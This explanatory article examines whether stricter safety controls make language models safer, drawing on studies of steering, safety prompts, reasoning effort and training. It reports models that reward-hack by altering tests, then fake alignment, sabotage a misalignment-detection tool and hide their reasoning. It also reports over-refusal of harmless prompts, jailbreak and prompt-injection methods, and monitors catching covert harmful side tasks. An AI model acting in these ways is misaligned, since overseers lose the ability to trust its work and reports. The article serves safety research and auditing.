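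An example from Sun and colleagues suggests that the bias is usually large enough. When asked to describe an attack on a utility company, one of their models complied at a temperature of 0.1, described a fictional attack and added some protective advice at 0.5, and refused at 1.0. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour depends on what the router has learned, so they tested the dial instead of relying on the formula.

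In one study, researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results of four safety benchmarks. Average safety improved consistently as the temperature rose, while scores for knowledge, coding and mathematics stayed about the same. The average could hide a reversal on one benchmark, but there are none in the more detailed results, which cover two temperatures.

| Share of safe answers at 0.5, then 0.8 | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
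|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| WildChat | 89.5% → 91.1% | 75.7% → 82.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.8% → 93.2% | 70.4% → 86.4% |
| PAIR | 94% → 96% | 69% → 77% |
| ReNeLLM | 76% → 80% | 78% → 83% |

The models also wrongly refused a few more prompts. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share they answered fell from 95.2% to 93.2% for Llama and from 82.8% to 79.2% for the DeepSeek model.

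This is good evidence that 0.8 is at least as safe as 0.5 on these benchmarks, but it covers only two of the 11 settings. The safety measure is also lenient. A language-model judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and Sun and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe, even though an answer rated 4 contains explicitly prohibited content under the judge's instructions. If a higher temperature turned some refusals into answers rated 4, the measured safety rate wouldn't change.

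### Steering for other purposes can change safety

An operator might steer a model for reasons unrelated to refusal, perhaps to make it less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited steering vectors for nine such traits in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 32 billion parameters). They used strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, with negative values steering away from the trait.

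Each model received 100 harmful requests in plain form and with each of two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak forbids the usual language of refusals, and the other asks the model to open with a sentence of agreement. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering had much less effect on plain requests, usually changing attack success by less than 15 points. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change was 3 points on plain requests and 21 points with the agreement jailbreak.

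The linear account predicts which vectors should be dangerous. Adding a vector *v* at strength *m* changes the refusal component by

*m* × (length of *v*) × (cosine similarity between *v* and *r*).

A vector that points partly away from refusal should therefore raise attack success as its strength increases, and one that points partly towards refusal should lower it. Li and colleagues found this pattern. With the jailbreak that dictates the opening, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in every model except the smallest, where it explained 2%. In the smallest model, it still explained 88% with the other jailbreak and 66% with plain requests.

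In larger Qwen models, attack success also depended more steeply on this similarity, so a vector that was harmless in a small model may be harmful in a larger one.

These figures don't show that the response was monotonic. Li and colleagues measured each vector's effect as the difference in attack success between the lowest and highest strengths, divided by the gap between those strengths. A reversal in the middle of the range wouldn't affect this number.

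Li and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. If this overlap caused the whole effect of steering on attack success, removing it should have nearly eliminated that effect. The average effect shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part. The overlap is still a useful warning sign, but an operator can't make a vector safe just by subtracting it.

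Steering a model towards opposing LGBTQ rights lowered attack success and sharply raised false refusals. A tester who measured only attack success could conclude that making the model more prejudiced had made it safer.

### Safety instructions in prompts

Most operators cannot access a model's activations, so they turn up caution by writing a firmer safety prompt, whose strength cannot be set as a number. Firmer wording may push the activations towards refusal, but it is not guaranteed to push them further than milder wording does, or in the same direction.

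Siu and colleagues tested an extreme case, a system prompt that told the model to answer everything with "I can't fulfill that request". The models refused harmful and harmless requests alike, so their answers no longer showed which requests they would normally refuse, but their activations still did. When the researchers added the instruction only to the prompts they used to choose between candidate directions, their method chose the same layer and token position as without the instruction in 10 of 12 cases.

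The effect was larger, and varied between models, when Siu and colleagues also added the instruction to the prompts they used to compute the directions. They removed each resulting direction with a simpler formula that deletes the component altogether, then tested the models without the instruction. Attack success was 17% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 89% when the instruction had affected only the choice of direction, and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 63%. The same one-sentence instruction had made the refusal direction harder to isolate in Qwen and easier to isolate in Llama, so an operator shouldn't expect a firmer prompt to act like a fixed amount of steering.

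A user's instructions can also weaken the effect of a system prompt. The jailbreaks in Li and colleagues' audit are a few lines of instructions, yet they made some steered models far easier to attack. A firmer safety prompt might work on plain requests but fail when a user gives contrary instructions, so an auditor should test both.

Direct evidence that prompting causes reversals is weaker than the evidence that steering does. For example, when Abdulkadir added safety instructions to Mistral-7B, the apparent reversals were consistent with chance.

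Before a full audit, an operator with access to a model's weights could do a quick check by running the same harmful requests under the mild and firm prompts and comparing the average refusal component under each. A lower average under the firm prompt would be a reason for concern, given how well the refusal direction predicted attack success in Li and colleagues' audit. A higher average wouldn't prove that the firm prompt was safer, since refusals can fall when the push towards refusal is too strong.

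### When turning caution up worked

| Experiment | State of the model | Settings | Result as the setting rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Weakened refusals | No steering, 1, 2, 3 | Attack success fell at 1, with reversals at higher strengths |
| Joad and colleagues, averages | Safety training intact | 10 to 100 for Gemma, 0 to 1 for Llama | Refusals rose, apart from dips of 1 or 2 points |
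| Joad and colleagues, Llama features | Safety training intact | 1.0 to 1.2 | Refusals of harmful requests fell for 7 of 11 directions |
| Sun and colleagues | Extra safety training | 0 to 1 | Average safety rose |

Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with its safety training intact, and it refused more as they increased the strength, until it refused almost everything. Siu and colleagues first removed the same model's refusal direction, and stronger steering then made it more harmful. The most likely reason for the difference is that the intact model still had a working refusal mechanism for the steering to activate. But the experiments also used different formulas, and the first measured refusals while the second measured successful attacks.

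Llama's refusals fell when Joad and colleagues steered it with autoencoder features, even though its safety training was intact. The way they built the direction seems to have mattered, because directions built from ordinary differences of averages caused no such fall in the range they tested. The detailed sweep stopped at a strength of 1, but a separate run at 2.5 produced refusal rates of 88% or more for ten of the 11 directions.

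Sun and colleagues' dial has an advantage over both kinds of steering because the model still works at the dial's top setting. Turning the dial up shifts weight between experts that were each trained to produce sensible answers, whereas a steering vector can push activations as far as the operator likes. This may be why the dial worked well across its whole range, but no experiment has isolated the cause. A good test would apply the same steering strengths to an intact and a weakened copy of one model and have people judge how harmful the answers are.

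## Reasoning effort and safety

Steering a model requires access to its weights, but almost any developer can change its reasoning effort. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the effort setting controls how long it spends on them. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. With many open models, developers can instead set a budget, which limits the number of tokens used for reasoning.

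Vendors offer the reasoning effort setting so that customers can trade speed and cost against quality. It wasn't built as a safety control, but developers have argued that more reasoning makes models safer. In the best-known case, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that many text attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. If that holds generally, higher effort is the stricter setting, and testers can look for reversals as they would with a filter.

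Operators can also lower this setting without noticing. According to *Anthropic Just Revealed 12 New Rules for Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* (Deepak, 2026), the default effort was high for Opus 5 and is medium for Opus 5.5, so an operator who upgrades without choosing a level moves from high to medium. In Anthropic's tests, the new model at medium did at least as well as the old one at high on several coding and office tasks, but those results are not evidence about harm. The effort labels also don't correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning, since the new model tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*.

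### Harmful requests hidden in long documents

The clearest safety gains from reasoning effort come from a test in which the model has to work out that a request is harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, scattered the fragments through text from books, and asked the model to describe the procedure they implied. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, the same lenient rule that Sun and colleagues used for their safety dial.

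The table shows the share of safe responses from two open OpenAI models, averaged over three ways of splitting the requests.

| Model and length of surrounding text | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, fragments only | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Safety does not fall in any row as effort increases. Each figure for GPT-oss-120b is based on about 300 prompts, so the rises at 64,000 tokens are far too large to be chance, although the last step in the top row (91% to 92%) could easily be. The length of the text mattered at least as much as effort. The model was less safe at high effort with 64,000 tokens of text than at low effort with none, so an operator who raises the effort and also adds longer documents may get more harmful answers.

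One of the published numbers looks wrong. Fu and colleagues report that 27.0% of low-effort responses were safe across all context lengths, but the rates of 72% and 12% would give an overall average of 28% even if every response at 16,000 tokens had been unsafe. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the gains from effort are so large.

GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning suggests why higher effort helped. At low effort, the model failed to recognise the harm in 73% of all cases, and in another 20% it gave a warning but complied anyway. At high effort, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. Extra reasoning therefore mostly helped the model recognise harm. It was less effective at preventing the model from complying after a warning, so these cases rose from about a fifth of the failures to more than two fifths.

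The model could usually piece the fragments together. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of harmless requests that were split up in the same way. Fu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing a request and judging it compete for a limited amount of reasoning, which would explain why low effort harmed safety most on the harder puzzles.

### Longer reasoning under attack

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, directly controlled how long 12 open models reasoned, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, their software ended the reasoning and prompted the model for a final answer. If the reasoning was about to end early, the software added the word "Wait" to extend it.

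Wu and colleagues used three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material the model is processing, such as a document to summarise. In prompt extraction, a user tries to make the model reveal a secret in its system prompt. The third was a plain harmful request. They first scored only the final answers, then the reasoning on its own. The table gives their examples of how the share of safe results changed as the budget grew.

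| Attack | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: falls by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: steady at around 70% | Several models: fall by 20% to 40% |

The two columns mostly describe different models, but the averages over all 12 models follow the same pattern. Longer reasoning made the final answers safer or left them about as safe, but it made the reasoning itself less safe for every type of attack.

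The final answers improved when the prompt contained an explicit rule, such as an instruction to ignore any commands in the data. More reasoning gave the model more opportunity to identify and apply the rule. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps less with harmful requests because they are more ambiguous. The contrast with the hidden requests above also fits a simpler explanation. A plain request for bomb-making instructions contains nothing hidden for reasoning to uncover, so a model that answers it after 100 tokens of reasoning will probably still answer it after 16,000.

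### Why the reasoning column had to fall

Suppose a system prompt contains a password, and the harm is that the password appears anywhere in the reasoning. Let *E*ₖ be the event that it appears within the first *k* tokens. If it appears in the first 1,000 tokens, it also appears in the first 2,000, so

Pr(*E*₁₀₀₀) ≤ Pr(*E*₂₀₀₀).

The proof for a plain threshold filter applies here in reverse, because extending the reasoning can only add harmful text. For a leaked password, the direction of the result was therefore certain before the experiment, and the experiment's contribution is the size of the effect.

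Wu and colleagues also show how fast the risk could grow. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being the harmful one, whatever came before it, the chance of harm within *L* tokens is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ.

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the password, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens, 10% over 1,000 and 80% over 16,000. Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that has firmly decided to keep the password secret may have almost no chance of writing it later.

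The inequality also depends on the fact that a longer budget continues the same reasoning. A vendor's effort setting may instead change how the model reasons from the first word, so high-effort reasoning could leak less than low-effort reasoning. Only testing would show whether it does.

### Who can see the reasoning

Whether more effort makes a system safer thus depends on the harm measure, and the right measure depends on what reaches the attacker. For prompt extraction, a password in visible reasoning is as useful to an attacker as one in the answer. Visible reasoning can also reveal dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out. Prompt injection is different, because the attacker usually wants to change the model's final action. A model that starts the planted task in its reasoning and then drops it counts as a failure in the right-hand column, even though the attacker has gained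 nothing.

A model that can act while it reasons can do harm even if its reasoning is hidden from users. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside tools while reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning resisted these instructions fell from 100% to about 87%. The tools were simulated, so this is only a proof of concept, but a real call to send an email or delete a file would do its harm before the model gave its final answer.

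Attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning as well. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

There is, however, a good reason to let a monitor read a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes tests of whether its models can carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test when the monitor couldn't see the reasoning. When monitors could see it, they almost always caught the model. Operators would therefore do well to show the reasoning to the monitor while hiding it from users.

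### Does reasoning help most where a model is already robust?

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a vision model, o1-v, on photographs that attackers had subtly altered to make models misidentify them. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reasoning protects a model by helping it apply a rule, such as "ignore any text in the image". On this account, the model can't apply the rule if the attack has already damaged its ability to understand the input and follow instructions about it. Extra reasoning should therefore help more when the training data resembled the components of the attacked input.

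The researchers tested one part of this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The versions differed in how much adversarial training (training on deliberately attacked inputs) they had received. The researchers wrote an insulting sentence on a picture, then let an attacker with full access to the model adjust the pixels to make the model repeat it. They ran the attack with an ordinary prompt and with one telling the model to ignore text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss is safer because it means the model is less likely to produce the insult.

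| Version | Adversarial training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | A lot | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The rule protected the most robust version, made little difference to the middle one, and appears to have helped the attacker against the weakest. After 100 steps, the weakest version's loss was already 2.9 with the rule and 6.4 without it. If the effect is real, a safety prompt caused a reversal, but McDonald and colleagues averaged only two runs per figure, and the runs for this version varied widely.

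This experiment added a rule and not more reasoning. Other tests varied the amount of computation:

- Repeating the rule in the prompt, a crude way of making the model do more work, forced the attacker to take many more steps against a robust model.
- Limiting the attacker to smaller pixel changes let less robust models benefit from extra computation too.
- A larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, gained little from longer reasoning on altered photographs until the researchers retrained its image-processing part on attacked images. It then gained considerably more.

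The second of these is the most persuasive because it changes the attack but not the model, so differences between models can't explain the result. In an example from the third, both models were shown an altered photograph of a weevil. The retrained model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in its reasoning and relied on it. The original model mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer.

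The hidden-request results fit the hypothesis, because "robust" here means that the model can still make sense of the input. GPT-oss-120b gained most from effort at 64,000 tokens, where it was least safe, but it could still read the fragments at that length. It failed to judge them, and more reasoning can fix that. An operator can't tell from a low safety score whether the model failed to understand the input or failed to judge it. She could find out by giving the model a harmless task with the same kind of input, as Fu and colleagues did.

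### Claude with and without thinking

Several Anthropic models let developers switch off extended thinking, the company's term for a separate reasoning stage. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers prompt injection in different environments. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports that in coding, the attacks never succeeded with or without extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. This result is consistent with monotonicity but can't show which setting is safer.

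Attacks did succeed when the model operated a computer through its screen. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for three models, gives these success rates for a single attempt:

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

Thinking made the two 4.6 models slightly safer. Mythos Preview, a later and much more resistant model, had a slightly higher attack success rate with thinking, which is technically a reversal. Anthropic describes a similar test of another model as 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. If it used the same design here, 12 of 2,800 attempts on Mythos Preview succeeded with thinking and 11 of 2,800 without. An auditor would need more than 300,000 attempts at each setting to have a good chance of confirming such a small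 increase.

If the Opus 4.6 test used the same design, its result is less certain than it looks. The 2,800 attempts at each setting would share 14 scenarios, so a few scenarios could account for the whole 2.2-point gap. If the attempts were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

Repeated attempts helped attackers far more than the model's thinking hindered them. VentureBeat reports that, with thinking on, the chance that an attacker had got through to Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. In web browsing, additional safeguards cut attack success against the same model from 80% to 7%. An operator worried about prompt injection should consider those safeguards before paying for more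 reasoning.

### Testing effort on current models

Thinking is always on in Opus 5.5, so a tester has to compare effort levels instead of switching it off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. If each model ran at its default, Opus 5 ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, so a change in the model could hide an effect of the setting. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes, Anthropic puts the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts at 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 7.1% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. With only one figure per model, an operator cannot tell whether low effort is riskier than high.

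Answering the question also takes many attempts when attacks rarely succeed. In the screen-based test, attacks succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5, and Anthropic considers the two rates indistinguishable. A tester would need about 18,500 independent attempts at each of two effort levels to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

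A tester would learn more from a task where attacks still work. Haiku 5.5's screen-based tests are a good candidate, because attackers got through within 15 attempts in 24.4% of them, compared with 0.2% in coding. The attacker should be free to adapt to each effort level, and the tester should count unsafe actions during the reasoning as well as harm in the final answer.

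## Stricter training that produced less safe models

Filters, steering and reasoning effort act while a model is in use, and the old behaviour returns when an operator restores the earlier settings. Developers also apply safety controls during training, such as an instruction not to cheat or a filter on the training text. These controls change what the model learns, so their effects stay in the weights after training and can appear in tasks that the developer never adjusted or thought to test.

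The definition of monotonicity changes only in that *H*(*s*) is now the harm done by a model trained at setting *s*, measured with the same tests for every model. The proof for a plain filter doesn't apply, because each setting produces a different model instead of blocking more of the same answers. Chance also matters more, because two training runs at the same setting can produce noticeably different models. An auditor therefore needs several runs per setting, no matter how many prompts she tries on each.

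### Forbidding a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more common. If the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, it is reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to do this. Their experiment had four steps:

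1. Take a pretrained model, which has learned from general text but has had no reinforcement learning.
2. Tell it about some hacks, either through invented documents added to its training text or through hints in the system prompt.
3. Train it by reinforcement on real programming tasks in which those hacks work.
4. Test it for misalignment, meaning behaviour that serves goals its developers did not intend.

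The model could use three hacks: ending the program before any test ran, returning an object that counts as equal to every value, or changing a configuration file so that failed tests appeared as passes.

When the model learned to hack, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training on human feedback fixed its behaviour in ordinary chats but not in programming work.

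MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with different lines added to the system prompt. The table orders them from strictest to most permissive.

| Line added during training | Misalignment after training |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem normally and don't use hacks | Higher than with no instruction |
| No instruction either way | The level for comparison |
| The task is "just to make the grading script pass" | 75% to 90% lower |
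| Please hack whenever possible, because it helps to test the environment | 75% to 90% lower |

With the permissive lines, the model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but it learned much less of the bad behaviour that otherwise came with hacking. The forbidding line, which was the stricter setting, produced the more misaligned model.

Anthropic recommends the milder of the two permissive instructions because training with the other, which explicitly asks the model to hack, also makes it hack more often. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

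### Why permission might help

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. In one it hacks the tests and scores 1. The other three are honest but fail, and score 0. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25. The hack scores 0.75 above average and each honest attempt scores 0.25 below, so training makes hacking more likely.

The score does not depend on the system prompt. If the prompt forbade hacking, training therefore rewards disobedience along with the successful hack, whereas a hack that the prompt allowed involves no disobedience.

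Anthropic's explanation is that text written by people links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat may pick up the rest as well. Giving the model permission to cheat breaks this link. Anthropic compares permitted cheating to lying in a party game, which reveals little about a player's ethics.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest a different mechanism. If the prompt already makes a model cheat, training changes the model less, and the habit doesn't carry over to prompts that don't ask for it. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. In one experiment, the examples were code that passed only the visible test. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model later cheated less under ordinary prompts than it did after the same training without the request. Across four sets of experiments,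 prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a parallel paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly argue that a trait spreads less when the prompt makes it unsurprising.

If the second mechanism is at work, the model should cheat less. That happened in the fine-tuning experiments, but Anthropic's model kept hacking even though it lost most of its other misalignment, which fits the association account better. Wichers and colleagues found that the method also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests in some cases.

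Under both explanations, forbidding hacks backfires only because the scoring still rewards them. Fixing the tests so that hacks no longer work also makes training stricter, but there is no reason to expect the same harm from it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems that had deliberately wrong tests, running each condition five times. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, while those trained with Anthropic's permissive lines scored about the same as models that never hacked. Removing the hacks from the environment also kept misalignment low.

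Jose and Stastny's results are good independent support for the permissive half of the result, although there wasn't much misalignment to prevent. When the model learned to hack, its average misalignment score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298, excluding one test that critics consider unrealistic. Jose and Stastny didn't test a line forbidding hacking, so they provide no evidence that one increases misalignment.

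Researchers also tried giving permission earlier, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models trained without the documents. Part of that gap existed before the model learned to hack, but its scores also rose more afterwards. A developer can't assume that permission helps wherever it appears in training.

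In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models that readily learned to hack but became misaligned inconsistently. They tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo-7B, from forbidding hacks to requesting them. On two tests they saw the most misalignment with "inoculation prompts", which may mean the permissive ones, but they call the result less clear than Anthropic's. The experiment can't establish how the prompts rank, because each had only one training run and rates of misalignment were low.

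The length of training seems to matter. The model learned to hack under all six prompts, fastest when the prompt asked for hacks and slowest when it forbade them. A developer who stopped early might find the prompt that forbade hacks safest, because the model hadn't yet learned to hack. Longer training could then reverse the prompts' order of safety.

Earlier work that Jose and Stastny cite tested both parts of the claim with supervised fine-tuning on examples of realistic cheating, such as plausible code that hid the expected test results in its error handling. Lines forbidding the cheating did not make the models measurably more misaligned, and an extreme version, which said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat this way, seemed to reduce misalignment slightly. A simple line permitting the cheating hardly changed how often the models pretended to be aligned. Only a long prompt,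 similar to the one used to generate the examples, prevented them from doing so.

These results narrow Anthropic's finding but do not contradict it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies the same answers under every prompt and does not learn by trial and error that breaking a rule is rewarded. Developers have more reason to worry that simple permission failed, because they may not know in advance what form the cheating will take.

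### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

Part of the benefit may arise because developers include the permissive line in training prompts but leave it out of test prompts. A model that learned to cheat only on prompts with that line may misbehave mainly when the line is present.

Another analysis that Jose and Stastny cite tested for this effect in seven fine-tuning experiments. Irrelevant lines, including one that described the assistant as a chess player, sometimes reduced misalignment too. In the three experiments on broad misalignment, rewording the permissive line from example to example removed most or all of its benefit. The analysts couldn't determine how much of the benefit this effect explains in general. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Wichers and colleagues found that four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse than requests to cheat.

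Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that tests can easily miss such behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Inoculation prompting left similar gaps. Misalignment returned when the models were given the prompt used in training, a harmless prompt of similar form, or even a prompt with the opposite meaning. An operator's safety instruction could therefore trigger the behaviour it forbids. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the models learned from their own answers or from examples with written reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably resembles those conditions more closely.

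*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for these triggers. In the paper's experiments, prompts that restored more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those of the training prompt. An auditor with access to the weights could use this closeness to choose which prompts to test first.

### Training against stronger attacks

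The reversal is much clearer in adversarial training of image classifiers. The developer alters the pixels of training photographs to mislead the model, then trains it to label them correctly anyway. The perturbation budget is the most any pixel may change, written as a fraction of the 255 brightness levels. Training with a larger budget should give more protection.

Finding the most damaging change usually takes many small steps, each of which requires another calculation through the network. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step instead:

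*δ* = *ε* × sign(slope of the loss at the original image).

Here *ε* is the budget, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made this low-compute method work by starting from a random point within the budget. They varied the step size while limiting the total change to 8/255. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Every test used the same strong attack and budget.

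| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| One step of 16/255, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven smaller steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

A step of 10/255 was slightly better than one of 8/255, but 16/255 left the model with no protection. The failed model was also the most accurate of the five on ordinary images, so a developer who tested only on those would have preferred it.

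Raising the budget also causes this collapse. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that the random start worked up to a budget of 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy under attack at 10/255. They tested each model at its own training budget, so the second faced a stronger attack. The stronger attack can't explain the fall to zero, because ten-step training still gave about 31% accuracy at 16/255.

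The cause is that one large step can miss the dangerous changes. Suppose the loss on one image depends on the size of a change as follows:

| Change, in brightness levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The loss rises at first, so a single step of 8 goes in that direction, but it lands where the loss is only 0.2. The altered image is easier for the model than the original, and the model learns nothing from it. A step of 4 would have reached the weak point, so the larger step is a weaker attack on this model. Training can produce models whose loss has this shape.

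In one training run, accuracy under a strong attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with the one-step attack would have thought that robustness had doubled. Penalising visibly bad reasoning carries a similar risk, because it has led models to conceal that reasoning.

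Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the slope of the loss. Before it, slopes at nearby points within the budget had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so one step was a good guide. Afterwards the figure was 0.05. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to training:

penalty = average of 1 − cos(slope at *x*, slope at *x* + *η*),

where *x* is an image and *η* is a random change within the budget. This prevented the collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than the plain one-step method. Stopping early is cheaper, but as the first table shows, it can cost a lot of ordinary accuracy.

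*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) later reported the same collapse with a different one-step attack. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) attributes the collapse to models that fit the one-step examples but behave unpredictably on other altered images, and proposes another penalty. For developers with enough computing power, training with several smaller steps is still the simplest protection, although even two-step training collapsed when the attack was allowed to make large changes to the images.

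### Removing toxic text

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data, and the strictest filter removes all of it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether this makes the model less toxic. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each level.

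Without steering, filtering 4chan text out of the training data reduced toxicity, as expected. On prompts from the Toxigen dataset, the model trained without 4chan text had a toxicity score of 41.4 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Steering both models away from toxicity reversed the order. Weak steering reduced the scores to 36.3 and 16.3, and strong steering to 19.8 and 2.6. Among steered models, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share of 4chan text and rose at higher shares, but stayed below that of the model trained without any.

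Two ordinary kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), gave the same pattern. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table starts with the strictest filter and gives toxicity scores on Toxigen and a second dataset, Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Toxic share of pretraining data | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Fine-tuning, second dataset | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, second dataset |
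|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The differences after fine-tuning are small, but DPO reduced toxicity far more in models that had seen some toxic text.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model represents toxicity. They measure a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction in the activations and any other feature's direction. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore represent toxicity in a direction close to those of unrelated features, so suppressing toxicity would disturb them too. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations slightly more accurately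 when the training data included 4chan.

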